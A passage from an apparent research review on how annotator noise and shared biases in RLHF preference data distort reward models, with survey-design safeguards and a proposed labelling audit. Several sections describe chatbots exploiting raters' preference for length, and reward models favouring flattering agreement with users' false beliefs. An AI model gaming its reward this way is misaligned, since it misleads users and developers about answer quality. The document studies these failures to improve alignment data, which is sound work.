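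*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that the effects of mood or stress average out only if annotators work independently and the effects are centred on each annotator's usual judgment. If strain makes everyone a little more inclined to choose the comforting reply, no amount of averaging will remove that bias, even if they all work independently.

### When annotators toss coins

Suppose one explanation of a rental contract deserves a reward 2 points higher than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one wins 88% of comparisons. If annotators decide 40% of the comparisons by tossing a coin, it wins less often:

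0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 50% = 73%

A developer who fits the model to these choices will infer a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The gap has halved, but the better explanation still ranks higher.

Half of the coin tosses produce the label the annotator would have given anyway, so 40% coin tosses have the same effect as reversing 20% of labels. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on direct preference training with noisy labels, gives the general rule, where η is the share of labels reversed:

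observed win rate = true win rate + (1 − 2 × true win rate) × η

Every win rate moves towards 50%, but none crosses it unless more than half the labels are reversed. Large gaps shrink more than small ones.

| True reward gap | Gap inferred with 40% coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.32 |

A gap of 4 is twice a gap of 2, but after the coin tosses it looks only a third larger. Random errors can therefore make the reward model understate how much worse a dangerous reply is than a mediocre one, even when it ranks them correctly.

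Labelling errors also make labels less informative. According to *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), reversing a share ε of labels multiplies the estimation error by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 when ε is 20%. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many labels to compensate when 20% are reversed, and no number would be enough at 50%.

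### When annotators share a lean

Now suppose the shorter explanation is better by 0.5, so careful annotators would choose it 62% of the time. If they choose at random in 40% of comparisons, it wins 57% of the time. If instead nobody chooses at random but everyone favours length, which adds 0.8 to the longer explanation's appeal, the longer one is ahead by 0.3 and wins 57% of the time. The two results look equally clear to the developer, but the second favours the worse explanation.

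| Judgments of the pair | Majority picks the better reply, with coin tosses | Majority picks the better reply, with the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The lean doesn't reverse every pair. If the shorter explanation were better by more than 0.8, it would still be preferred, and if the longer one were better, the lean would only exaggerate its advantage.

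A lean of 0.8 is fairly large, about twice the advantage an Arena reply gained from being one standard deviation longer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the lean towards longer replies in preference data as consistent but modest. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data.

Correcting for a bias towards longer replies is risky because length is sometimes useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts, one that balanced the lengths in the data and one that scored length separately. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply.

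The same arithmetic applies when developers add cheap labels from an AI judge. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula for the expected squared error of each training step. With AI labels alone, it becomes:

error = bias² + variance / number of labels

Collecting more labels reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias. If AI labels have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1 each, even an unlimited number of them leaves a mean squared error of 0.01. A hundred unbiased human labels with the same variance would give the same error. A mixture can be more accurate than either, and Frankel and colleagues adjust the proportions automatically during training. But their method treats the human labels as correct, so if people favour longer responses, it will treat that preference as correct too.

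Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias in annotators' preferences carries over to the reward model even with unlimited human comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the reward model will on average give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's false belief than to replies that correct it whenever the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement. Log-odds give more weight to strong preferences, so a few agreeing replies that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that win narrowly. Annotators could therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that gives correction higher scores on average.

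Real preference data varies in how far it leans towards flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore override many correct labels.

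### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how labelling errors affect real reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons. Wu used two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested both on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Wu measured accuracy, which is how often the model scored the annotator's choice higher than the other reply, and the reward margin, which is how much higher it scored that choice on average.

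According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's when about 33% were. This roughly matches the coin-toss formula, which predicts that a true gap of 2 should halve at about 20% and a very small gap at 25%. Accuracy hardly changed when only a few labels were swapped.

| Labels swapped | Drop in the smaller model's accuracy | Test pairs on which its choice changed |
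|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A smaller margin does no harm by itself. If every score shrinks by half, a developer can get the same chatbot by optimising twice as hard. The changed choices are more worrying. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model reversed its choice on 11% of pairs, but accuracy barely changed because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. "Right" here means matching one annotator's label, which may be an error.

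Random swaps also made the smaller model's scores depend more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Swaps weaken every pattern in the labels, but a simple pattern like length may be easier to learn from noisy data than a subtle one like good advice. If so, random labelling errors can still bias the model, and the coin-toss formula is too optimistic.

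Wu then swapped 30% of labels, targeting either the pairs with the smallest margins or those with the largest. Swapping the smallest-margin pairs removed nearly all of what both models learned, while swapping the largest-margin pairs left most of it intact. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

This result is surprising because labels on close pairs should contain little information, and a wrong label on a clear pair should distort the scores more. Wu suggests that close pairs have a disproportionate influence on what a reward model learns, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The result matters because people probably make most of their errors on close pairs, as the repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggested. But Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, which is a much more severe fault than guessing,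 since an annotator who can't tell two replies apart will still pick the better one half the time.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to choose replies. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels scored the replies that each reward model rated highest. With half the labels swapped, the chosen replies were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on those labels, gave its top replies higher scores when there were more replies to choose from. The highest of 64 meaningless scores will usually be higher than the highest of four, so a rising reward is no evidence that the labels were good.

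Wu did not train a chatbot with these reward models, and both were small by current standards. The larger one tolerated more swaps, so bigger models might tolerate more still.

### Errors that training can exploit

Mathematics and code offer a cleaner test of full training, because researchers can add errors to a reward that they know is correct. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the effect of a randomly faulty checker depends on one number:

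J = share of correct answers rewarded − share of incorrect answers rewarded

As long as J is above zero, the theory predicts that training will reach the same result as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps.

Some models come close to this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a version of the Chinese model Qwen that improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions had been reversed. With correct rewards it reached 76%. But the performance of a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts that this would only delay learning. A developer therefore can't assume that random errors are harmless to one model because they did little harm to another.

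Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was accepting nearly all the model's wrong answers. Because almost every answer then earned a reward, the model had little left to learn from and its progress stalled. When the checker instead rejected correct answers because of their format, the model stopped using that format and then learned normally.

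The effect of a labelling error therefore depends on whether a model can earn more reward by exploiting it. If raters favour longer replies, a chatbot can easily exploit that by writing more. It may not be able to exploit a consistent error in how people use a rating scale. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded labels performed about as well when the researchers systematically shifted the grades.

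### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. They compared how much each PluriHarms participant's ratings varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much a random selection of that person's ratings varied. The less consistent half of the participants rated requests 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

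The researchers also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority label on 18.6% of requests, but their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half disagreed on another 11 requests, and the 18.6% figure seems to combine both counts. Most PluriHarms requests are also borderline, so a small shift in ratings can change the majority label.

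These results don't show which half is right, since the requests vary in severity and a careful person should rate them differently. Someone who gives 90 to both a mild question about self-harm and a dangerous one will look more consistent on that theme than someone who gives them 10 and 90, and will also have a higher average. Part of the 13-point difference could therefore come from people who treat a whole subject as harmful.

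Ghafouri and colleagues think ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean one way, but they leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a trained model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimated each annotator's reliability from how often the person's choices matched an inferred true preference, dropped comparisons that looked like ties, and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed.

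The benefits were mostly modest. The method was tested with standard direct preference training on a dataset from 227 annotators. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, it raised a Llama model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Removing the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about raised the Llama model's rate to 45.2%, but slightly lowered its raw win rate on a second benchmark. The gains were often larger with a training method called SimPO, which had badly damaged some models. In the worst case, on another dataset, weighting raised a Llama model's win rate on the second benchmark from 12% to 26%, still below the 32% it scored before any of this training.

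Huang and colleagues measured how much people agreed with each other, and Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent each person's own answers were. Neither measure can detect a bias that everyone shares.

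## Which survey safeguards carry over to preference data

Economists designed many of their safeguards to stop people from overstating how much they would pay, which annotators can't do when they choose between two explanations of a rental contract. Other safeguards address confusion, carelessness and leading questions, which also affect annotation. Chen and colleagues conclude from the PRISM data that researchers should evaluate reported preferences against their intended use. The same applies to safeguards: a developer mostly needs to identify the right reply, so a safeguard that only lowers every answer by the same amount doesn't help.

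| Safeguard in surveys | Closest equivalent in annotation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about bias ("cheap talk") | Warning that people favour long or flattering replies | Does not carry over |
| Honesty oath | Promise to read both replies and give one's own view | Carries over with changes |
| Certainty question | Rating of how much better a reply is, or how sure the annotator is | Carries over with changes |
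| No-opinion option | Separate buttons for a tie and for "can't judge" | Carries over |
| Statement that answers matter | True account of what the labels will train | Carries over with changes |
| Pretesting with interviews | Interviews about how annotators understand the task | Carries over |
| Split-sample test | Random assignment of wording and order | Carries over |
| Scope test | Errors of graded severity | Carries over with changes |
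| Repeated questions | Hidden repeats of the same pair | Carries over |
| Full reporting | Published instructions, screens, recruitment and exclusions | Carries over |

### Warnings and promises

Researchers use a cheap talk script to tell respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if the money were real. According to the OECD chapter on contingent valuation, these scripts reduce this hypothetical bias but don't eliminate it. Most of the experiments used paid university students, who could be given a long script. Shorter scripts, which would suit a survey of the public, produced discouraging results.

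An equivalent script for annotators would warn them that people favour long or flattering replies. Published tests of such a warning are hard to find, and there is good reason to expect problems. Survey respondents usually overstate what they would pay, so a warning that lowers their answers usually helps. But a longer reply may be the better one, and an annotator who has just read a warning about length may reject it anyway. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that attempts to remove length bias from reward models backfired in this way. A developer would do better to show annotators what each reply contains than to warn them against long or flattering ones.

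Respondents who take an honesty oath promise to answer truthfully. The OECD chapter describes oaths as promising but cites only a handful of studies. In a study of sushi made with insects, people who took an oath offered to pay less than people who read a cheap talk script or did neither. In a study of two British cultural institutions, the oath lowered the average offer with or without cheap talk. Lower offers are an improvement only if people were otherwise overstating what they would pay, and a study without real payments can't establish that.

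Annotators have little reason to lie about which reply they like, but they have a reason to skim. A promise to make an effort, such as reading both replies to the end, would therefore be more useful than a promise to be honest. A developer could ask a random half of its annotators to make this promise and compare the two halves on questions with known answers. The promise is easy to ask for, but we won't know how much it helps until someone runs this test.

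### Letting people express doubt

Some surveys follow the payment question with another about how certain the person is. In an experiment with real payments, Champ and Bishop found that people who were more certain were more likely to pay. Economists can therefore count an uncertain yes as a no.

Certainty also helped in a study of mortality risk in Canada and the United States, which the OECD chapter describes. People said what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over ten years by either 1 in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000. If payments were proportional to the benefit, people would pay five times as much for the larger reduction.

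| How confident people were in their answer | Ratio of median payments, Canada | Ratio of median payments, US |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Less confident | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Neither ratio for confident people differed significantly from 5, but the two are too far apart to be precise estimates. The ratios for less confident people fell short of 5.

AI researchers already filter out weak or uncertain preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left out the "slightly better" answers. Huang and colleagues got mixed results when they removed the comparisons that annotators felt least sure about.

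The economists' rule for uncertain answers doesn't transfer, because a comparison has no cautious answer like "no". Deleting every doubtful comparison leaves the reward model with mostly easy cases, and Wu's experiments suggested that close pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. Giving doubtful comparisons less weight is safer than deleting them. Confident answers can still come from shortcuts, since someone who always picks the longer reply may feel quite sure about it.

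A no-opinion option keeps some uncertain judgments from being recorded as preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The NOAA panel recommended including a no-opinion option.

Annotators need separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell", because a single tie button mixes the two. A developer can train on the response of a tenant who finds two explanations equally good, since it expresses a preference, or at least an indifference. But a tenant who can't tell which explanation is legally correct has expressed neither, and the pair should go to someone who knows the law.

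Developers can keep real ties in the training data by treating each as half a win for either reply:

loss for a tie = −½ × ln P(A beats B) − ½ × ln P(B beats A)

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the two replies have equal scores, so every tie pulls the scores together. Tired annotators may press a "can't judge" button to finish sooner, so a developer should watch for people who use it far more often than others who see similar pairs.

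### Telling annotators what their answers do

Survey designers tell respondents that their answers may influence policy. The tree-planting experiment by Vossler and colleagues provides some evidence that this helps among people who believe it. A developer can easily tell annotators that their labels will train a chatbot, but this may change the question they answer.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed a learning system would use those answers. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm. A developer wants this from people choosing rules for a chatbot, but not from people reporting which reply helped them. The developer should tell annotators truthfully how it will use their labels, and clearly state which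 of these two jobs they have.

What annotators believe about the AI also matters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But if the car will still make mistakes after training, an annotator who rewards the short road may be teaching it to take a route where a mistake could send it off the cliff.

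They tested the effect of such beliefs on people who compared 15 pairs of driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one was faster and the other left more room for error. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we ignore ties, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

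Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the experiment shows a difference only between two extreme introductions. The researchers recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks, then dropped eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only answers given with extreme confidence, which could distort the comparison because the videos may have changed which questions people felt confident about.

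Changing annotators' beliefs helps only if the new beliefs are more accurate. Dandekar and colleagues tested this by simulating an agent that crossed a grid with dangerous squares. The simulated annotators assumed that some fraction of its moves were random.

| What annotators assumed | Average score if the agent made no random moves | Average score if half its moves were random |
|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | −8.45 |
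| Half the moves random | 3.47 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the better result in both columns. At intermediate rates, however, labels that assumed a perfect agent sometimes did best, even though the agent made some random moves.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about an agent's known limits, or periodically showing them its current behaviour during training. A similar approach could help with chatbots, though the experiment did not include any. Suppose a chatbot gives two explanations of a rental contract. One states an exact legal deadline from memory, and the other tells the tenant where to look it up. If the deadline is right, the first reply is more useful. An annotator who knows that the chatbot often gets deadlines wrong might still prefer the second, because rewarding the first would encourage the chatbot to guess.

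### Testing the question before using it

Even a careful explanation can fail, so survey designers hold interviews and focus groups before they collect data, as the Alaskan team did. In the mortality study, researchers used two grids of coloured squares to show two people's risks of death, and about 12% of respondents picked the wrong person when asked who was more likely to die.

The equivalent for annotation is to watch a few people compare replies, ask them to think aloud, and then ask what they took "better" or "helpful" to mean. These interviews can reveal that annotators misread a term the same way every time, which consistency checks miss. Some projects already do part of this. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset, Community Alignment, whose annotators could ask questions about the task during a training phase. Such questions show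 what confuses people, but they help only if someone collects them and rewrites the instructions. Interviews need hardly any change to work for annotation, and they may be more useful there than in surveys because words like "better" and "helpful" are so vague.

A split-sample test gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In valuation surveys, these tests have exposed many effects. For example, people can rank policies differently when they see them together instead of one at a time. Kern and colleagues ran a split-sample test with five layouts of a tweet-labelling task. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores to slightly reworded prompts with the same meaning, though the researchers don't present it as a controlled experiment. A developer can run a better test at little cost, since annotation software can assign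 the wording at random.

Every reward model assumes a formula for how people turn what they value into a choice. If people use a different formula, the trained model will misrepresent what they value. Researchers usually try to fix this by improving the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to bring people's choices closer to it, in a more ambitious use of random assignment.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. A move on ordinary road costs 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep costs 50 and ends the game. They then compared short stretches of driving. RLHF usually assumes that people prefer the stretch that earned more points. An alternative is that they prefer the one with less regret, which is the number of points that the moves gave up compared with the best possible play:

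P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points of A − points of B)))

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the destination. In stretch A it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for −2 points. In stretch B it makes three moves in the right direction, for −3. The first formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. But after A the vehicle is 13 moves away and can finish with at most 35 points, while after B it can still get the full 40. A has a regret of 5 and B has none, so the second formula predicts that people will choose B more than 99% of the time. If people sensibly choose B and the developer assumes the first formula, the reward model may learn that coins are bad.

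The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one formula or the other, and repeated the second in a new game.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards points earned | Shift towards lower regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the points or the regret beside each stretch | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it and choose by it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
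| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small | Could be chance |

Showing the figures isn't practical, because a developer who already knew the true points wouldn't need annotators. Teaching is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may be why the lesson didn't transfer. People who hadn't been taught already followed the regret formula fairly well, so there was also less room for improvement.

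Changing the wording of the question is the easiest method, but its effects are the hardest to predict. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards points, as intended. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle had ended up, including by luck, but the only significant shift was towards the regret formula, which is based on the quality of the decision and excludes luck. Developers shouldn't trust their own reading of an instruction without testing it, because even researchers who write a question for a specific purpose can get a different effect.

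The influenced choices mostly produced better reward models, meaning that a vehicle trained with those models more often played almost perfectly. But data from the group taught to choose by points did worse than data from the untaught group. The researchers attribute this to a technical weakness of the points formula.

All of these groups are small, and the researchers excluded many participants. In the wording study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 people, for failing a test about the game or for preferring a stretch that ended in disaster. They used nine people per group because in one group they couldn't find a tenth who passed. In the first teaching study, they removed nine of 19 people from each of two groups but only one of 11 from the group that learned about regret, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. If more than half the respondents to a valuation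 survey were lost to confusion, the designers would go back to their interviews.

### Whether teaching changes the preference

Teaching people to make choices that fit a formula might change what they want, and the developer would then be training the AI on preferences it had helped create. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how a person uses their values to make a choice, not the values themselves.

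This reply works well for the game because the researchers fixed the points and taught them to everyone. They also checked whether the lessons had simply taught people more about the points, and concluded they had not. The reply is weaker for a rental contract, where nobody has set the points. If a developer teaches annotators to judge explanations by their immediate outcomes, the annotators may stop caring about a warning to check local law. Their choices would look the same whether the teaching had changed their values or only how they expressed them.

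The formulas differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models treats a reply as a single step, where the differences largely disappear, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. If an AI agent spends an hour booking a trip, it matters whether annotators reward a good decision or a lucky result, and the instructions should specify which. For single replies, their study supports testing the wording more strongly than it supports teaching annotators a formula.

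### Errors of different sizes and repeated pairs

Valuation surveys often pass scope tests, which check whether people offer more for more of the good. The OECD chapter reports a review in which 31 of 35 studies that compared separate groups found that people did. The result can also depend on presentation. In one study, people's offers hardly responded to the size of a reduction in risk when researchers described it only in words, but responded clearly when they also showed it in a picture.

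Developers can build the equivalent by inserting errors of different severity into a good reply. For the rental contract, a minor error might be a misspelt street name, a moderate one a wrong office address, and a serious one advice to stop paying rent. Annotators who spot any error will choose the clean reply, so its win rate may be near 100% against all three versions. Annotators should therefore also say how much better the clean reply is, or compare the importance of corrections to different replies. If they miss serious errors, highlighting the passages where the replies differ may help, much as the picture did.

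Repeated questions carry over most directly. Ghafouri and colleagues measure an annotator's consistency over time as the share of repeated items that get the same answer, and they use the same calculation for reworded pairs and reversed pairs. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeats these checks need. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has already used deliberate repeats on a small scale.

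### Reporting how the labels were made

A second survey firm could repeat the Alaskan study only because it had the questionnaire. Full reporting lets other people check whether the answers are accurate, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how NLP researchers report human annotation, using an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers often reported how they had recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they had labelled. They often left out the annotators' training, pay, language proficiency and backgrounds, how much the annotators had agreed, and how disagreements were settled. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven, and studies that used people to evaluate models were especially likely to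 omit such details.

They scored each task as follows:

reporting score = details reported / details that apply to the task

A paper doesn't lose points for omitting agreement between annotators if its task had only one, but if the task involves subjective or social meaning, the paper should also report five facts about the annotators' backgrounds. The score measures how openly a paper reports its procedure, so a paper that describes a bad procedure in full will score well.

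The AI model's agreement with labels that people had settled by discussion was 0.606, where 1 is perfect, about the same as people's agreement with one another (0.585). That is only moderate agreement, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the score of any one paper. Part of the difficulty came from the papers themselves. The team dropped 20 of the 61 papers it started with for its hand-labelled set, because the coders couldn't settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or found its structure too complicated.

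Community Alignment is a useful example of what to publish. Its documentation gives the number of annotators (3,603), their five countries, hourly pay of $28 to $90 depending on education and country, and the median number of conversations per person (26). It also states that annotators were to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric, which helps developers judge whether disagreement in the data might be legitimate.

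A general checklist may miss some details that reports on preference data should include. A developer should publish the exact question, a screenshot of what raters saw, the rule for ordering replies, the models that wrote them, how it handled ties, and how many people and judgments it removed and why. The removals matter because they can be large and uneven, as in the studies of the driving game. Commercial developers may not want to publish all this, but they can at least require it from their data vendors.

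### An audit of 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer is buying 100,000 comparisons of chatbot replies and wants to know what the labels measure. It should start by interviewing about 20 annotators and fixing whatever confuses them. Before seeing any results, it should also write down what it will do about each possible outcome. Then it can add four sets of extra judgments.

| Set | Extra judgments | What the developer learns | Precision |
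|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats | 2,000 | How often people make the same choice again | About 2 percentage points either way |
| Two wordings of the question | 1,000 each | Whether the wording shifts choices | Detects a shift of about 6 points |
| Errors of three severities | 500 each | Whether worse errors count for more | Detects a difference of about 9 points |
| Pairs matched for length | 1,000 | Whether the better reply still wins | About 3 points either way |

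This adds 6,500 judgments, or 6.5%, to what the developer was already buying. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks would be expensive but think checking small subsets can reveal a good deal. Nobody yet knows how much checking is needed to noticeably improve the data.

To measure how consistently people choose, the developer picks 2,000 pairs at random and shows them to the same people again at least several days later. If 68% of the choices match, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 2,000), or 2.0 points. The replies in each repeated pair should stay in the same order, so that only time has changed. The developer can measure the effect of order separately, without collecting extra data. If the software randomises the order when it first shows each pair, people with no bias towards either side will pick the left-hand reply 50% of the time. With 100,000 comparisons, the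 developer can measure that share to within 0.3 points.

To test whether wording affects judgments, two groups judge the same 1,000 pairs, one with each version of the question. The developer needs to choose an outcome in advance, such as how often people pick the longer reply, because changes in opposite directions could otherwise cancel out. If each group picks the longer reply about half the time, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or 2.2 percentage points. A real shift has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 6.3 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

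These figures hold only if the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same person tend to be alike. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how strongly one person's judgments correlate. With 20 judgments per person and a ρ of 0.05, the margin for the repeats grows from 2.0 to 2.9 points, and the smallest detectable shift from wording grows from 6.3 to 8.7. Having more people make fewer judgments each reduces the problem.

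A test with graded errors uses flawed versions of a reply whose errors differ in severity. Independent experts agree on how severe the errors are before any annotator sees them. Each annotator compares a given reply with only one flawed version, as in a scope test with separate groups, and says how much better the preferred version is.

To measure the effect of length, experts pick 1,000 pairs in which they agree that one reply is better, and editors bring the two replies to the same length without changing the points they make. If the better reply won 70% of the time before the edit and 55% after it, its advantage over chance would have fallen from 20 points to 5, which would mean that three-quarters of the advantage depended on length. Pairs of replies that make the same points at different lengths can confirm the result.

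### When to exclude, down-weight or start again

The audit results can show which of the treatments that Ghafouri and colleagues propose the labels need.

| Result | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A person fails easy comparisons and repeats choices no better than chance | Exclude the person's labels |
| Almost everyone chooses at random on a kind of content, such as routine greetings | Exclude that content |
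| People repeat their choices more often than chance but not reliably | Give the labels less weight |
| Wording or order shifts choices noticeably | Change the instrument |
| Interviews reveal different readings of "better" | Change the instrument |
| Serious errors count for no more than trivial ones | Change the instrument, or use annotators with more expertise or better tools |
| The better reply loses its advantage at equal length | Change the instrument, and don't train on the old labels until the new ones are in |

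The repeats alone are too few to justify excluding anyone. If each annotator repeats 20 pairs, someone with a typical 68% chance of giving the same answer again on each pair has a 7% chance of matching on ten or fewer. Someone who answers at random has a 41% chance of matching on more than ten. Ten easy comparisons with known answers separate the two much better. An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least eight right, compared with 5% for someone answering at random.

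For down-weighting, the earlier model of error gives a convenient rule. If people depart from their usual answer with probability e, a label is worth about (1 − 2e)² as much as a perfect one, because a developer needs that many more labels to get the same precision. Since self-agreement is 1 − 2e(1 − e), this simplifies to:

weight = 2 × self-agreement − 1

Self-agreement of 50% gives a weight of zero, and 100% gives a weight of 1. With the rates from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a "much better" label would get a weight of 0.48 and a "slightly better" label 0.17. Unlike a weight based on agreement with the majority, this one isn't lower for people whose tastes are unusual but steady. However, it is high for people who always pick the longer reply, so a developer should use it only after the test for length.

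Weighting can also move results in one direction. Weighting the PluriHarms ratings, for example, would probably make a chatbot stricter. A developer should compare which responses win before and after weighting, then train one reward model on each version of the data and see which model better predicts new choices.

If the instrument is faulty, the developer needs new labels, because neither filters nor weights can recover what people would have said to a better question. The developer therefore has a strong reason to run the audit on the first few thousand comparisons, before paying for the other 95,000. If two wordings give different results and the interviews don't show which one people understood as intended, the developer can use both and treat the difference as a measure of its uncertainty.

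### Faults that an audit would miss

The audit can detect a bias only if it varies whatever triggers that bias. Annotators who like flattery will still prefer flattering responses a week later, under both wordings and when the responses are equally long. A developer who suspects this can add pairs that differ only in flattery, but can't design such pairs for a bias they haven't thought of. The audit also can't detect errors that neither the annotators nor the experts can see.

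The audit also can't recover the views of people who never took part, or show how the advice turned out. A tenant who repeats her choice after three days may still regret it when her landlord replies. Annotators may also apply a preference consistently in every test even if the instructions taught it to them.

Training also changes the replies, so the chatbot will write things that were rare or absent in the 100,000 comparisons. The developer would have to audit comparisons of the new replies to find out whether people can judge those too.
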